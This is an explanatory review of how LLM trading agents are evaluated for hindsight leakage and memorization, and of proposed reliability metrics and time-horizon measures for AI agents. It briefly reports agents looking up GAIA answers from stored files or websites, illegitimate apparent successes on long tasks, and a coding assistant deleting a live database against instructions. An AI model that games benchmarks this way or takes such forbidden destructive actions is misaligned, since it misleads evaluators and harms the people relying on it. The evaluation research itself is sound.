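An agent that can search for documents may retrieve some written after the simulated date. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 published studies and warns that later information can enter through revised financial statements, corrected news, and notes that the agent saved after a later trade. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) notes that several 2026 models have search or other tools on by default. Unless the researcher turns these tools off, the training cut-off does not keep later information from the model.

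The choice of assets can also introduce hindsight. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's largest US companies. An equal investment in each returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for an S&P 500 index fund, because the list includes only companies that stayed large. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in FinCon, a trading agent. Its designers considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, a count they could not have made before the test period ended.

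Researchers can check automatically whether an agent has seen news or prices from after a given day. Wang's method replaces everything after that day with random data, replays the agent's recorded replies, and checks that nothing the agent saw up to that day has changed. With the original settings, the method missed three of the four kinds of leak that Wang planted in the 2026 runs, because the agent made no decisions on the chosen days. After Wang moved the checks to decision days, they caught all 48 planted leaks across the three market periods. But the method inspects only what the agent receives, so it can't detect what a model memorized in training.

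### What the models remember

To test memory, Wang gave models the name of a share and a 20-day period in 2022, with no data, and asked how the price had moved. The guesses of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. For periods after its training cut-off, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.55. That interval includes 0, so the model may have been guessing. Memory varied widely between models. For the 2022 periods, the correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

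A model that can recall an outcome when asked may still not use it in a decision. To investigate this, Jia gave 15 models monthly snapshots of US economic data, varying only the date, and asked them to predict market movements. Some snapshots had the true date, some had no date, and some had a false date 66 months away. Jia measured how much more often each model predicted a fall in 11 crisis months than in three calm years.

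Showing the true date widened that difference by 23.7 percentage points for one Qwen model from 2026, although the economic data stayed the same. Jia also tested false dates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference between crisis and calm months was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the predictions by the false date than by the true one. The model made pessimistic predictions for data labelled 2008, whatever period they came from.

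All six of the 2026 models that Jia tested reacted to dates in this way, but none of the three 2024 models with usable results did. One of those three, a model with 70 billion parameters, could recall outcomes up to its cut-off, so a test of recall alone would have overstated the problem for that model.

### A halved Sharpe ratio and its possible causes

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's memory of its training data affects trading results. They ran five agent designs, including FinMem, FinCon and TradingAgents, on Nasdaq-100 shares. All five used GPT-4o, whose training cut-off was October 2023. The researchers compared results from the second and third quarters of 2021, which the model could have read about in training, with results from the last two quarters of 2024, after the cut-off.

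Every agent did much worse in the later period, with Sharpe ratios falling by 51% to 62% and total returns by 50% to 72%. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were repeating memorized history.

Xu and colleagues object to this kind of inference because moving to a later window changes the market as well as what the model can remember, so a fall in performance does not by itself show memorization. Li and colleagues had partly anticipated this by choosing two periods with similar market returns, 13.79% and 13.35%. But two markets with the same return can differ in volatility and in their best-performing assets, so an agent may do well in only one of them.

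The size of the fall does not show that memory caused it, either. The median bank strategy in Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez's study lost even more of its Sharpe ratio after launch, and selection among configurations can explain such a fall. The five agents also provide less evidence than five separate tests would, because they used the same model and were tested on the same two half-years. Each half-year is also too short to measure a Sharpe ratio accurately.

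Another result in *Profit Mirage* fits poorly with the idea that the profits vanish. The paper tested nine existing systems on six assets from July 2024 to June 2025, a period entirely after GPT-4o's cut-off. TradingAgents beat buying and holding on all six, in both total return and Sharpe ratio. Hindsight in choosing the assets might have helped, since they included Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin, but memory of the test period could not have helped.

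Li and colleagues also ran two tests that didn't depend on comparing two markets. In one, they asked three models 2,000 questions about market events between January 2022 and June 2023, and average accuracy was between 85% and 93% for each type of question. In the other, they removed important news, replaced real prices with averages or random ones, and altered other inputs, and between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

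The models' answers to the questions show that they remembered the period. The results with altered inputs are harder to interpret, because an agent that nearly always buys would also make the same predictions after the changes. That test used only dates before the cut-off. Repeating it on later dates would have shown how much of this consistency was due to memory.

### Why scores before and after the cut-off are not enough

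Zhang and Stadie prove that the problem applies to any comparison of scores from before and after a cut-off. They measure error by the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. They then write the measured error as

m = m₀ − L,

where m₀ is the error the model would have made using only legitimate knowledge, and L is the reduction due to leaked information. After the cut-off, L is zero, so the test measures m₀. Before the cut-off, the test measures only the difference between the two.

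Suppose a model's average error is 0.15 on questions from before its cut-off and 0.20 on later ones, and let m₀ be the error it would have had on the earlier questions without leakage. If the model legitimately knew more about the earlier period, m₀ could have been 0.15, with no leakage. If both sets were equally hard for it, m₀ was 0.20 and leakage lowered the error by 0.05. If the earlier questions were harder, m₀ could have been 0.30 and leakage lowered the error by 0.15. Scoring more questions would measure the error on the earlier questions more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cut-off don't show that a test is free of leakage.

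Comparing a model's performance before and after its training cut-off can be misleading. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on ForecastBench, a collection of questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. They used only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so no model could have memorized the answers. They split the questions at the middle date and compared each model with the crowd's forecasts. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, with gaps of up to 0.061 in squared error. An auditor who mistook the middle date for the cut-off would have wrongly concluded that all four had memorized answers.

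Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency, since models know more about events near their cut-off and their knowledge then goes out of date. If they are right, the result also measures how performance decays, and a score from the first months after a cut-off will tend to overestimate performance in later months.

Even partial leakage can distort a score. In Zhang and Stadie's simplest model, leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true answer, which reduces the squared error by a share of w(2 − w). Suppose a language model without leakage would have given an event a 30% chance, and the event happened. Its squared error would have been 0.49. If a vague memory of the event moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 65%, the error falls by three-quarters, to about 0.12. The distortion is largest for surprising outcomes, where a forecast without leakage would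 have been furthest from the truth.

Researchers cannot separate leakage from recency using the scores alone. They can look for a sudden jump in error at the cut-off, on the assumption that legitimate knowledge fades gradually while memory of outcomes stops there. They can also compare the model with a similar one that could not have seen the answers.

They tested these methods by creating a leak of known size. They trained two copies of an open model on the same documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One document per question reduced that copy's error by about 0.01, and 64 reduced it by 0.063. The jump test found a change of 0.052 at the artificial cut-off for the copy with the leak and 0.012 for the other. But the leak had actually reduced error on the leaked questions by an average of only 0.024. Most of the leaked outcomes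 were "no", so the model had also learned to predict "no" more often, which made its later forecasts less accurate and exaggerated the jump. The jump test is therefore more reliable for detecting a leak than for measuring its size.

The clearest results on commercial models come from computer programming. LiveCodeBench contains 1,055 coding problems, each with the date of the contest that released it. Zhang and Stadie compared two older models with newer ones. Relative to the newer models, GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cut-off, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cut-off. Neither model had a significant drop at the other five dates tested. A change in problem difficulty would be unlikely to affect each model only at its own cut-off.

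The same approach found no significant jump on forecasting questions in four commercial models when the researchers compared them with models from other families. When they compared one of the four, GPT-5.5, with archived forecasts from two earlier GPT models, they found a jump of 0.078 at its cut-off in December 2025. The tests on the four models could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.05 to 0.11, so they could have missed smaller leaks.

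### Ninety-one runs in three markets

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, tests whether agents still show any skill once it accounts for these problems. It covers a crash and rebound in 2020, a falling market in 2022 and a rising one from January to November 2026. Six models from four companies traded the 56 shares, making decisions after every fifth market close. In "named" runs, the agents saw real company names and dates. In "blind" runs, Wang replaced names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescaled the prices.

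| Period | S&P 500 fund | Models' average returns, blind runs | Simple trend-following rule | Agents' average share in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% | 49% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% | 44% |
| 2026 | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% | 57% |

All six models beat the market in 2022 by holding less stock. To remove such effects, Wang calculated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the agent would have earned from its exposure to the market, small companies, growth companies and stocks that had recently performed well. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha.

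This is weak evidence about any single run, because the typical standard error was 7.2 percentage points a year, so only an alpha of about 14% a year would have been distinguishable from zero. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes a useful advantage shared by these agents unlikely. Wang also replaced the stock in each of the agents' decisions with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, while runs without skill would average the 50th.

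The runs also varied by chance. Two runs of the same model in the same period, with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so one run of each could easily have put many of them in the wrong order. Out-of-time testing of an agent therefore requires repeated runs as well as later data.

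GPT-5.6 Luna recalled 2022 well but did not trade better when it could see real names. Its average alpha in named runs was −1.7% a year in 2020, −0.2% in 2022 and +0.6% in 2026, so it did no better in the years it could remember. Seeing names did change how much the agents invested. Across 43 pairs of runs, the named run's beta, its sensitivity to market movements, was 0.21 higher on average, and its return was 1.3 points higher.

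These results show that strong memory doesn't always inflate a trading score, so researchers need to measure memory and score inflation separately. The results don't refute *Profit Mirage*, which tested different agents and models with different instructions.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to test only on events after the cut-off, which makes the test out-of-time in the ordinary sense. For a recent model, this leaves very little data. If the standard error in Wang's study shrinks with the square root of time, a true alpha of 5% a year would take about eight years to reach the usual threshold for significance, and an alpha of 2% would take about 52, but developers replace their models long before then. Testing only after the cut-off also excludes earlier crises, so a model released this year can't be tested this way on 2008 or 2020.

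Comparing models shortens the window further. The latest cut-off among Wang's six models is June 2026, so only the part of the benchmark from July to 11 November, a little over four months, falls after every model's cut-off. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, point out that each new model release shrinks the usable window.

The cut-off can be uncertain. Wang dates Claude Haiku 4.5's cut-off to July 2025, but Jia uses February 2025, probably because its developer, Anthropic, publishes one date for the training data and another for reliable knowledge. Jia also measured cut-offs by asking each model 20 times which way the market had moved on a given date, without supplying any data, and finding the last month for which its rate of recall exceeded 10%. For the 12 models with meaningful results, these cut-offs ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Some were up to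 eight months earlier than the developers' dates.

Starting a test at the earlier, measured date would be unsafe. Jia measured the end of GPT-5.5's knowledge at June 2025, but Zhang and Stadie found their jump at the official date, six months later. The model may have known little about market movements in those months but still have known the answers to other questions about that period. As Xu and colleagues note, failing to recall information in one test doesn't establish that a model lacks it.

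Masking, as in Wang's blind runs, allows longer tests because it hides clues that would let a model link the test data to its training data. Zhu and colleagues tried it on China's CSI 300 index of large companies. When they gave one model real company names but no prices, it still traded, and its median loss was 0.16%. When codes replaced the names and dates, it held only cash.

To test whether the masking worked, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify 200 masked examples. The best model named the right company within five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model got both the company (within five guesses) and the date (within seven trading days) more than 1.5% of the time. But these examples contained only prices and figures calculated from them. News is harder to disguise because it describes products and events. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026),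 a survey of trading agents, cites a study in which models worked out hidden company names and dates from small clues.

Masking also changes the system under test. A deployed agent will see real names and may legitimately use what it knows about a company's business. In Wang's study, hiding the names changed how much stock the agents held, so the blind scores come from agents that would behave differently in use. Telling a model to ignore what it knows avoids this problem but doesn't work reliably. Ren and colleagues describe a model that listed COVID-19 as a risk when it read company earnings calls from 2019, and instructing it to disregard later knowledge didn't help.

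Researchers can instead train a separate model for each year, using only text published by that year. Ren and colleagues report that ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of such models, achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. If the dates on their training text were right, the restricted models kept 54% to 62% of the apparent performance without seeing later text. The difference could come from leakage, or the unrestricted models could be better. This approach can show what a language model might have predicted in the past, but it can't test a commercial model someone wants to deploy now, because nobody can remove the later years from that model's training.

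Live arenas avoid every form of look-ahead by having agents trade as events happen. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month live test with two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. The best result on Tesla shares was a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, against 6.00 for buying and holding. Both ratios reflect an exceptional period in which the share price rose by 47%. The agent earned less, 41%, but with smaller swings. Over two months, luck alone gives an annual Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 2.4. The best result came from an agent using GPT-4.1, and the same design scored only 5.37 with GPT-4o and 1.60 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the 6.47 also partly reflects picking the highest of several scores.

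A live test can't be repeated. A model released next year can't trade on the days that determined the current ranking, and researchers can't rerun the test with a second seed to see how much of a result was chance. But the records remain useful. ForecastBench stores forecasts that models made before the outcomes were known, and Zhang and Stadie used some of them as the clean comparison that revealed GPT-5.5's jump.

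### What published studies report

Xu and colleagues checked whether the 18 studies in their review gave readers enough information to judge these problems. Not every question applied to every study, because some studies were simulations or proposals without a historical trading test.

| What the paper should document | Papers to which it applies | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
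| When each input became available and when trades took place | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether the model could remember the test period | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How the researchers chose the assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Selection among configurations, and variation between runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Separate results for at least two market regimes | 14 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The last row follows the review's text, in which four papers are described as reporting results for several regimes. The review's table lists six, adding FinCon and TiMi, another trading system. Four is the better figure because, according to the text, FinCon defined only one period, of high volatility, and TiMi's four cases covered different trading pairs instead of different market periods.

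The counts describe what papers disclose, and a poorly documented study may still have a sound result. Xu and colleagues also chose the 18 papers to cover a range of designs, so the proportions are not estimates for the whole field. Still, of ten papers that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year.

A paper could easily supply the missing information about memory by stating the exact model version and its training cut-off beside each test period, so that readers can see which results are out-of-time. None of the 16 papers to which the question applied did this for every model and period it tested.

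## Proposed reliability metrics for language-model agents

Suppose an airline tests an agent that handles refund requests, and the agent gets 60% of them right. It might solve the same 60 out of 100 requests every time, in which case the airline can find the other 40 and send requests like them to staff. Or it might have a 60% chance on every request, so that two customers with identical requests can get different answers. The success rate is the same either way, and the airline can't tell which is true by running each request only once.

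*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics to reveal such differences. The metrics are grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four headings that recur in safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and railways. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

### Consistency across repeated runs

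Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. The tester runs each task several times and records p, the share of runs that succeed. Then

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)².

A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The score equals twice the probability that two runs agree, minus 1, so a score of 0.60 means two runs of the same task agree about 80% of the time.

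An older measure, pass^k, is the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. Rabanser and colleagues credit it to Yao and colleagues, who in 2024 published τ-bench, a customer-service test for agents. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for one task is

pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n runs).

The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can check several attempts and keep one that works. Pass^k is closer to what an airline needs, because each customer gets only one attempt and the agent has to be right for one customer after another.

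The table applies these measures to an agent that tries four tasks five times each.

| Successes in five runs | Success rate | Outcome consistency | pass^2 | At least one success in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | No |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.475 | 75% |

The agent solves three-quarters of the tasks at least once in five runs, but only a quarter of them on all five. The task it always fails counts as perfectly consistent, so removing that task would lower outcome consistency to 0.47 even though it would raise the success rate to 0.80.

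An agent can fail most tasks and still score high on outcome consistency. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools, lists an agent with 12.9% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same consistency score as three agents with accuracies of 68% to 79%. Outcome consistency is therefore useful only alongside the success rate. Pass^k combines the two, so a low score doesn't show whether the agent is unable to do the tasks or does them inconsistently.

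The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it scores 0.20 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and chance often makes the split more lopsided than 3 to 2. Scores from tests with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

An earlier version of the formula had a more serious fault. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the project's results, that version gave a score of 0 to every task whose runs did not all have the same outcome. It would have given the agent in the table a score of 0.50 instead of 0.60. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the final paper uses the corrected formula.

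Two further metrics compare the actions an agent takes in different runs. The first uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often each type of action occurs. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the runs share no action types. The second compares the order of actions by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. Each score is 1 minus the average difference between runs.

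Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs a test. On the next run, it edits the file before reading it, then runs the test. Both runs contain the same actions equally often, so the first metric is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of three actions, so the second metric is 0.33. An auditor who needs to follow the agent's steps would care about that difference, but someone who only wants working code might not.

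Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation by the mean, averages the results, and computes

resource consistency = e^(−average ratio).

If costs and times typically vary by half their mean, the score is e^(−0.5) = 0.61. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.77 on GAIA, which corresponds to typical variation of roughly 62% down to 26% of the mean. A company with a fixed budget would need to allow for this variation.

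### Robustness to faults, formats and wording

Each of the three robustness metrics compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under the original ones:

robustness = accuracy under the change / original accuracy, with a maximum of 1.

An agent whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% scores 0.90, and so does one whose accuracy falls from 10% to 9%. A high score therefore doesn't mean the agent works well.

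Fault robustness covers failures such as timeouts and error messages from the agent's tools. Environment robustness covers format changes that keep the meaning, for example when a flight database renames its fields or writes 2:00 PM instead of 14:00. Prompt robustness covers different wordings of the same request. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

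In the experiment, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault. However, in the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2% of calls would return a lasting fault to the agent. This may partly explain why most models scored close to 1.

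### Predictability: whether an agent can flag its own failures

An agent that fails 30% of the time can still be useful if it flags its doubtful answers. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100, then compared the ratings with the results.

Their calibration score is 1 minus the expected calibration error of these ratings, and their discrimination score is the AUC with which the ratings separate successes from failures. The third metric uses the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error, turned round so that higher is better:

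Brier metric = 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Two agents that each succeed on 70 of 100 tasks show how the metrics differ.

| Confidence ratings | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% on successes, 30% on failures | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The agent with perfect calibration doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. With the other agent, a user could accept every answer rated above 50% and make no mistakes. The Brier metric ranks the two agents sensibly, but it also depends on the success rate. An agent that always states its own overall success rate scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds nine times in ten, even though it is no better at spotting its failures in the second case.

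### Safety and the overall score

For safety, GPT-4o reads the record of each task and looks for violations of set rules, such as changing a booking without the customer's consent or refunding the wrong amount. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. The severity metric is 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with violations, where a task counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its worst violation. Rabanser and colleagues combine them as

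safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those tasks).

Suppose one agent commits minor violations on 10 of 100 tasks, and another commits severe ones on 2. Their safety scores are 0.975 and 0.98, so the second agent scores slightly higher, even if it deleted customers' records both times.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score, because averages hide rare disasters, and treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. If an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%, averaging its safety with its consistency would make the catastrophes even harder to see. As the two agents above show, a buyer should also count severe violations instead of relying on the safety score.

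The overall score is the plain average of three parts:

- consistency, which averages outcomes, actions and resources, with the two action metrics sharing one third of the weight
- predictability, which is the Brier metric alone
- robustness, which averages faults, environment and wording.

Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists GAIA scores of 0.61 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness, which average 0.79.

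### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers dropped τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. The most noticeable effect was a rise in predictability scores, because an agent looks overconfident when it solves a task but a faulty answer key marks it wrong.

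Accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of releases, by the researchers' count, while overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Models took similar types of action in each run but varied the order.

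Most models handled faults and changed formats well, but some still had trouble with reworded requests, especially on GAIA. The most recent models broke the safety rules much less often than earlier ones. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Confidence ratings helped little on GAIA, where 12 of the 15 models scored lower on the Brier metric than they would have by stating their overall accuracy as their confidence on every task. This comparison is a little unfair because no model knew its accuracy in advance, but a user who had tested the model would know it.

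The size of the gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on the scales. Averaged over both benchmarks, the least reliable agent scores 0.69 on overall reliability and 16.7% on accuracy, and the most reliable scores 0.87 and 74.6%. Nearly every agent does well on faults and formats, which helps keep even the lowest reliability score high and makes the improvement look small. Measured by the remaining distance to a perfect score, the most reliable agent is 70% closer than the least reliable on accuracy and 58% closer on reliability, so reliability still lags, but by much less.

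Small differences between models may also be noise. With 26 tasks and a success rate of 80%, the choice of tasks alone gives accuracy a standard error of about eight percentage points. Consistency is also harder to compare between reasoning models and other models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so their runs include randomness that the other models' runs don't.

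In late November 2026, the tracker still showed the same 15 models. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it had no scores for later models such as GPT-6 Astra. It reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

The team had also closed three ways agents could find GAIA's answers. One file stored the answers next to the questions, a file path revealed the name of the benchmark, and some agents went to websites that host the answers. An agent that looks up the answer will appear both accurate and consistent, so such leaks can inflate reliability scores as well as success rates.

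### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

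To estimate a horizon, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of human time. In the usual logistic form,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b × d)),

where d is the number of times that the 50% horizon must double to reach the task's length, and b is how steeply success falls with each doubling.

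The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. tdko, a forum user, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The curve through those points has b = 0.56. If it also held for shorter tasks, GPT-5 would reach 95% success only on tasks of about four minutes, and 99% on tasks of about half a minute. These estimates are rough because they extend the curve far beyond what METR reports, but they show how misleading a 50% horizon can be for someone who needs an agent to work nearly every time.

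Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the ratio between them has stayed about the same. It also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, which inflates both horizons.

Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the metric, put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at seven months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length is doubling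 roughly every 3.6 months.

The new tests include work that is hard to score automatically. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A long time horizon on software tasks therefore does not measure reliability on work that requires judgment.

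The estimates for recent models have also been very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the test then had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

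Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

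Other proposals have less evidence behind them. *Agent Drift* (2026) introduces an agent stability index, which fell below its threshold after a median of 73 interactions in 847 simulated workflows. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions and doesn't establish how quickly real agents deteriorate.

### Objections to the twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own metrics because high capability ensures reliability only when an agent's accuracy is nearly perfect, and researchers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve.

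The formula for outcome consistency supports both sides. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². Measuring consistency therefore adds a lot of information at 60% accuracy, where it can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1, but little at 99%, where it must be at least 0.96. The other metrics are less redundant at 99%, because an agent that succeeds that often on the original wording may still fail when a user rephrases the request, and its rare failures may be severe.

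Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of metrics and weights is subjective, and recommend that users look at the individual metrics that matter to them and adjust the weights accordingly. Consistency, for instance, is undesirable in a brainstorming tool that should produce new ideas each time. The weights can considerably affect comparisons between agents. On GAIA, an agent with 25.7% accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for GPT-5.5, whose accuracy is 62.8%. If predictability counted for half the score instead of a third, the two would have almost the same reliability score.

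Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, so the scores describe particular combinations of model and scaffold. A different scaffold can change the results drastically. According to the team's *HAL* page at Princeton University, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, with a scaffold that used Anthropic's Claude Code than with the team's own. Rabanser and colleagues accept that other scaffolds could lead to different reliability profiles, and plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

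The researchers acknowledge that using a language model as the safety judge introduces its own errors. They chose it because people can't read thousands of long records. They want to add metrics that humans have validated or that need no judge.

Rabanser and colleagues also claim that their metrics could have given warning of well-known failures, such as when a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They matched metrics to these failures afterwards and did not test the systems involved, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

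### Whether the same agent stays reliable

The twelve metrics measure how an agent's behavior varies between runs and under changes the testers chose, while Rahman and Tabassum's volatility measure follows a model from year to year. Extra runs at one date, like the repeated trainings for the German mine, add no evidence about later conditions, such as a model update or new kinds of request.

Nobody knows how often each of the chosen changes will occur in use, or whether the list includes the one that will matter. Rabanser and colleagues note that their tests omit larger changes, such as a new version of a tool's interface or the migration of a database. A robustness score of 0.95 therefore measures how much of its accuracy an agent keeps under the tested changes, but not how likely next year's changes are to resemble them.

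Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, which is close to what the lender wanted certified. Rabanser and colleagues say this definition doesn't yet transfer to agents, because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet or what conditions it should work under. They offer their metrics as a first step. The tracker contains a bolder recommendation, that organizations require "reliability certification before deployment", which these metrics can't provide on their own.

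Princeton University's *Key Findings* page recommends re-testing agents at regular intervals to detect silent decline. But the experiment's 24-month trend compares different models by release date, and the experiment doesn't compare any model with itself at a later date.

An agent can change even if its owner leaves it alone, because most owners rent the model from a provider. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model behind a name but changes how it delivers that model. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. Either can make an earlier test result out of date.

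A few researchers have repeated tests at later dates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. The provider can update the model behind that name, so the change may have been product drift.

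The same review describes an earlier comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also asked the same version the same questions again and found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Without such a check, a researcher can't tell a change in the model from ordinary variation between runs.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more abrupt change in how strongly GPT-4o, acting as an evaluator, influenced agents that adapt to its judgments. The coupling score, which measures this influence, averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026. When the researchers repeated the test in June with the same procedure and the same dated model name, the score was exactly 0 in all eight runs. They conclude that an unannounced update to the model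 is the only plausible explanation.

That may be right, but a score of exactly 0 every time could also come from a technical fault, for example if the format of the replies changed and the researchers' software could no longer read them. The eight runs make the difference between the two months statistically clear, but the study covers only one pair of dates, so it doesn't show how often such changes occur. If GPT-4o did change, this also matters for the Princeton safety scores, because a later re-test with the same judge might reflect a change in the judge rather than in the agent.

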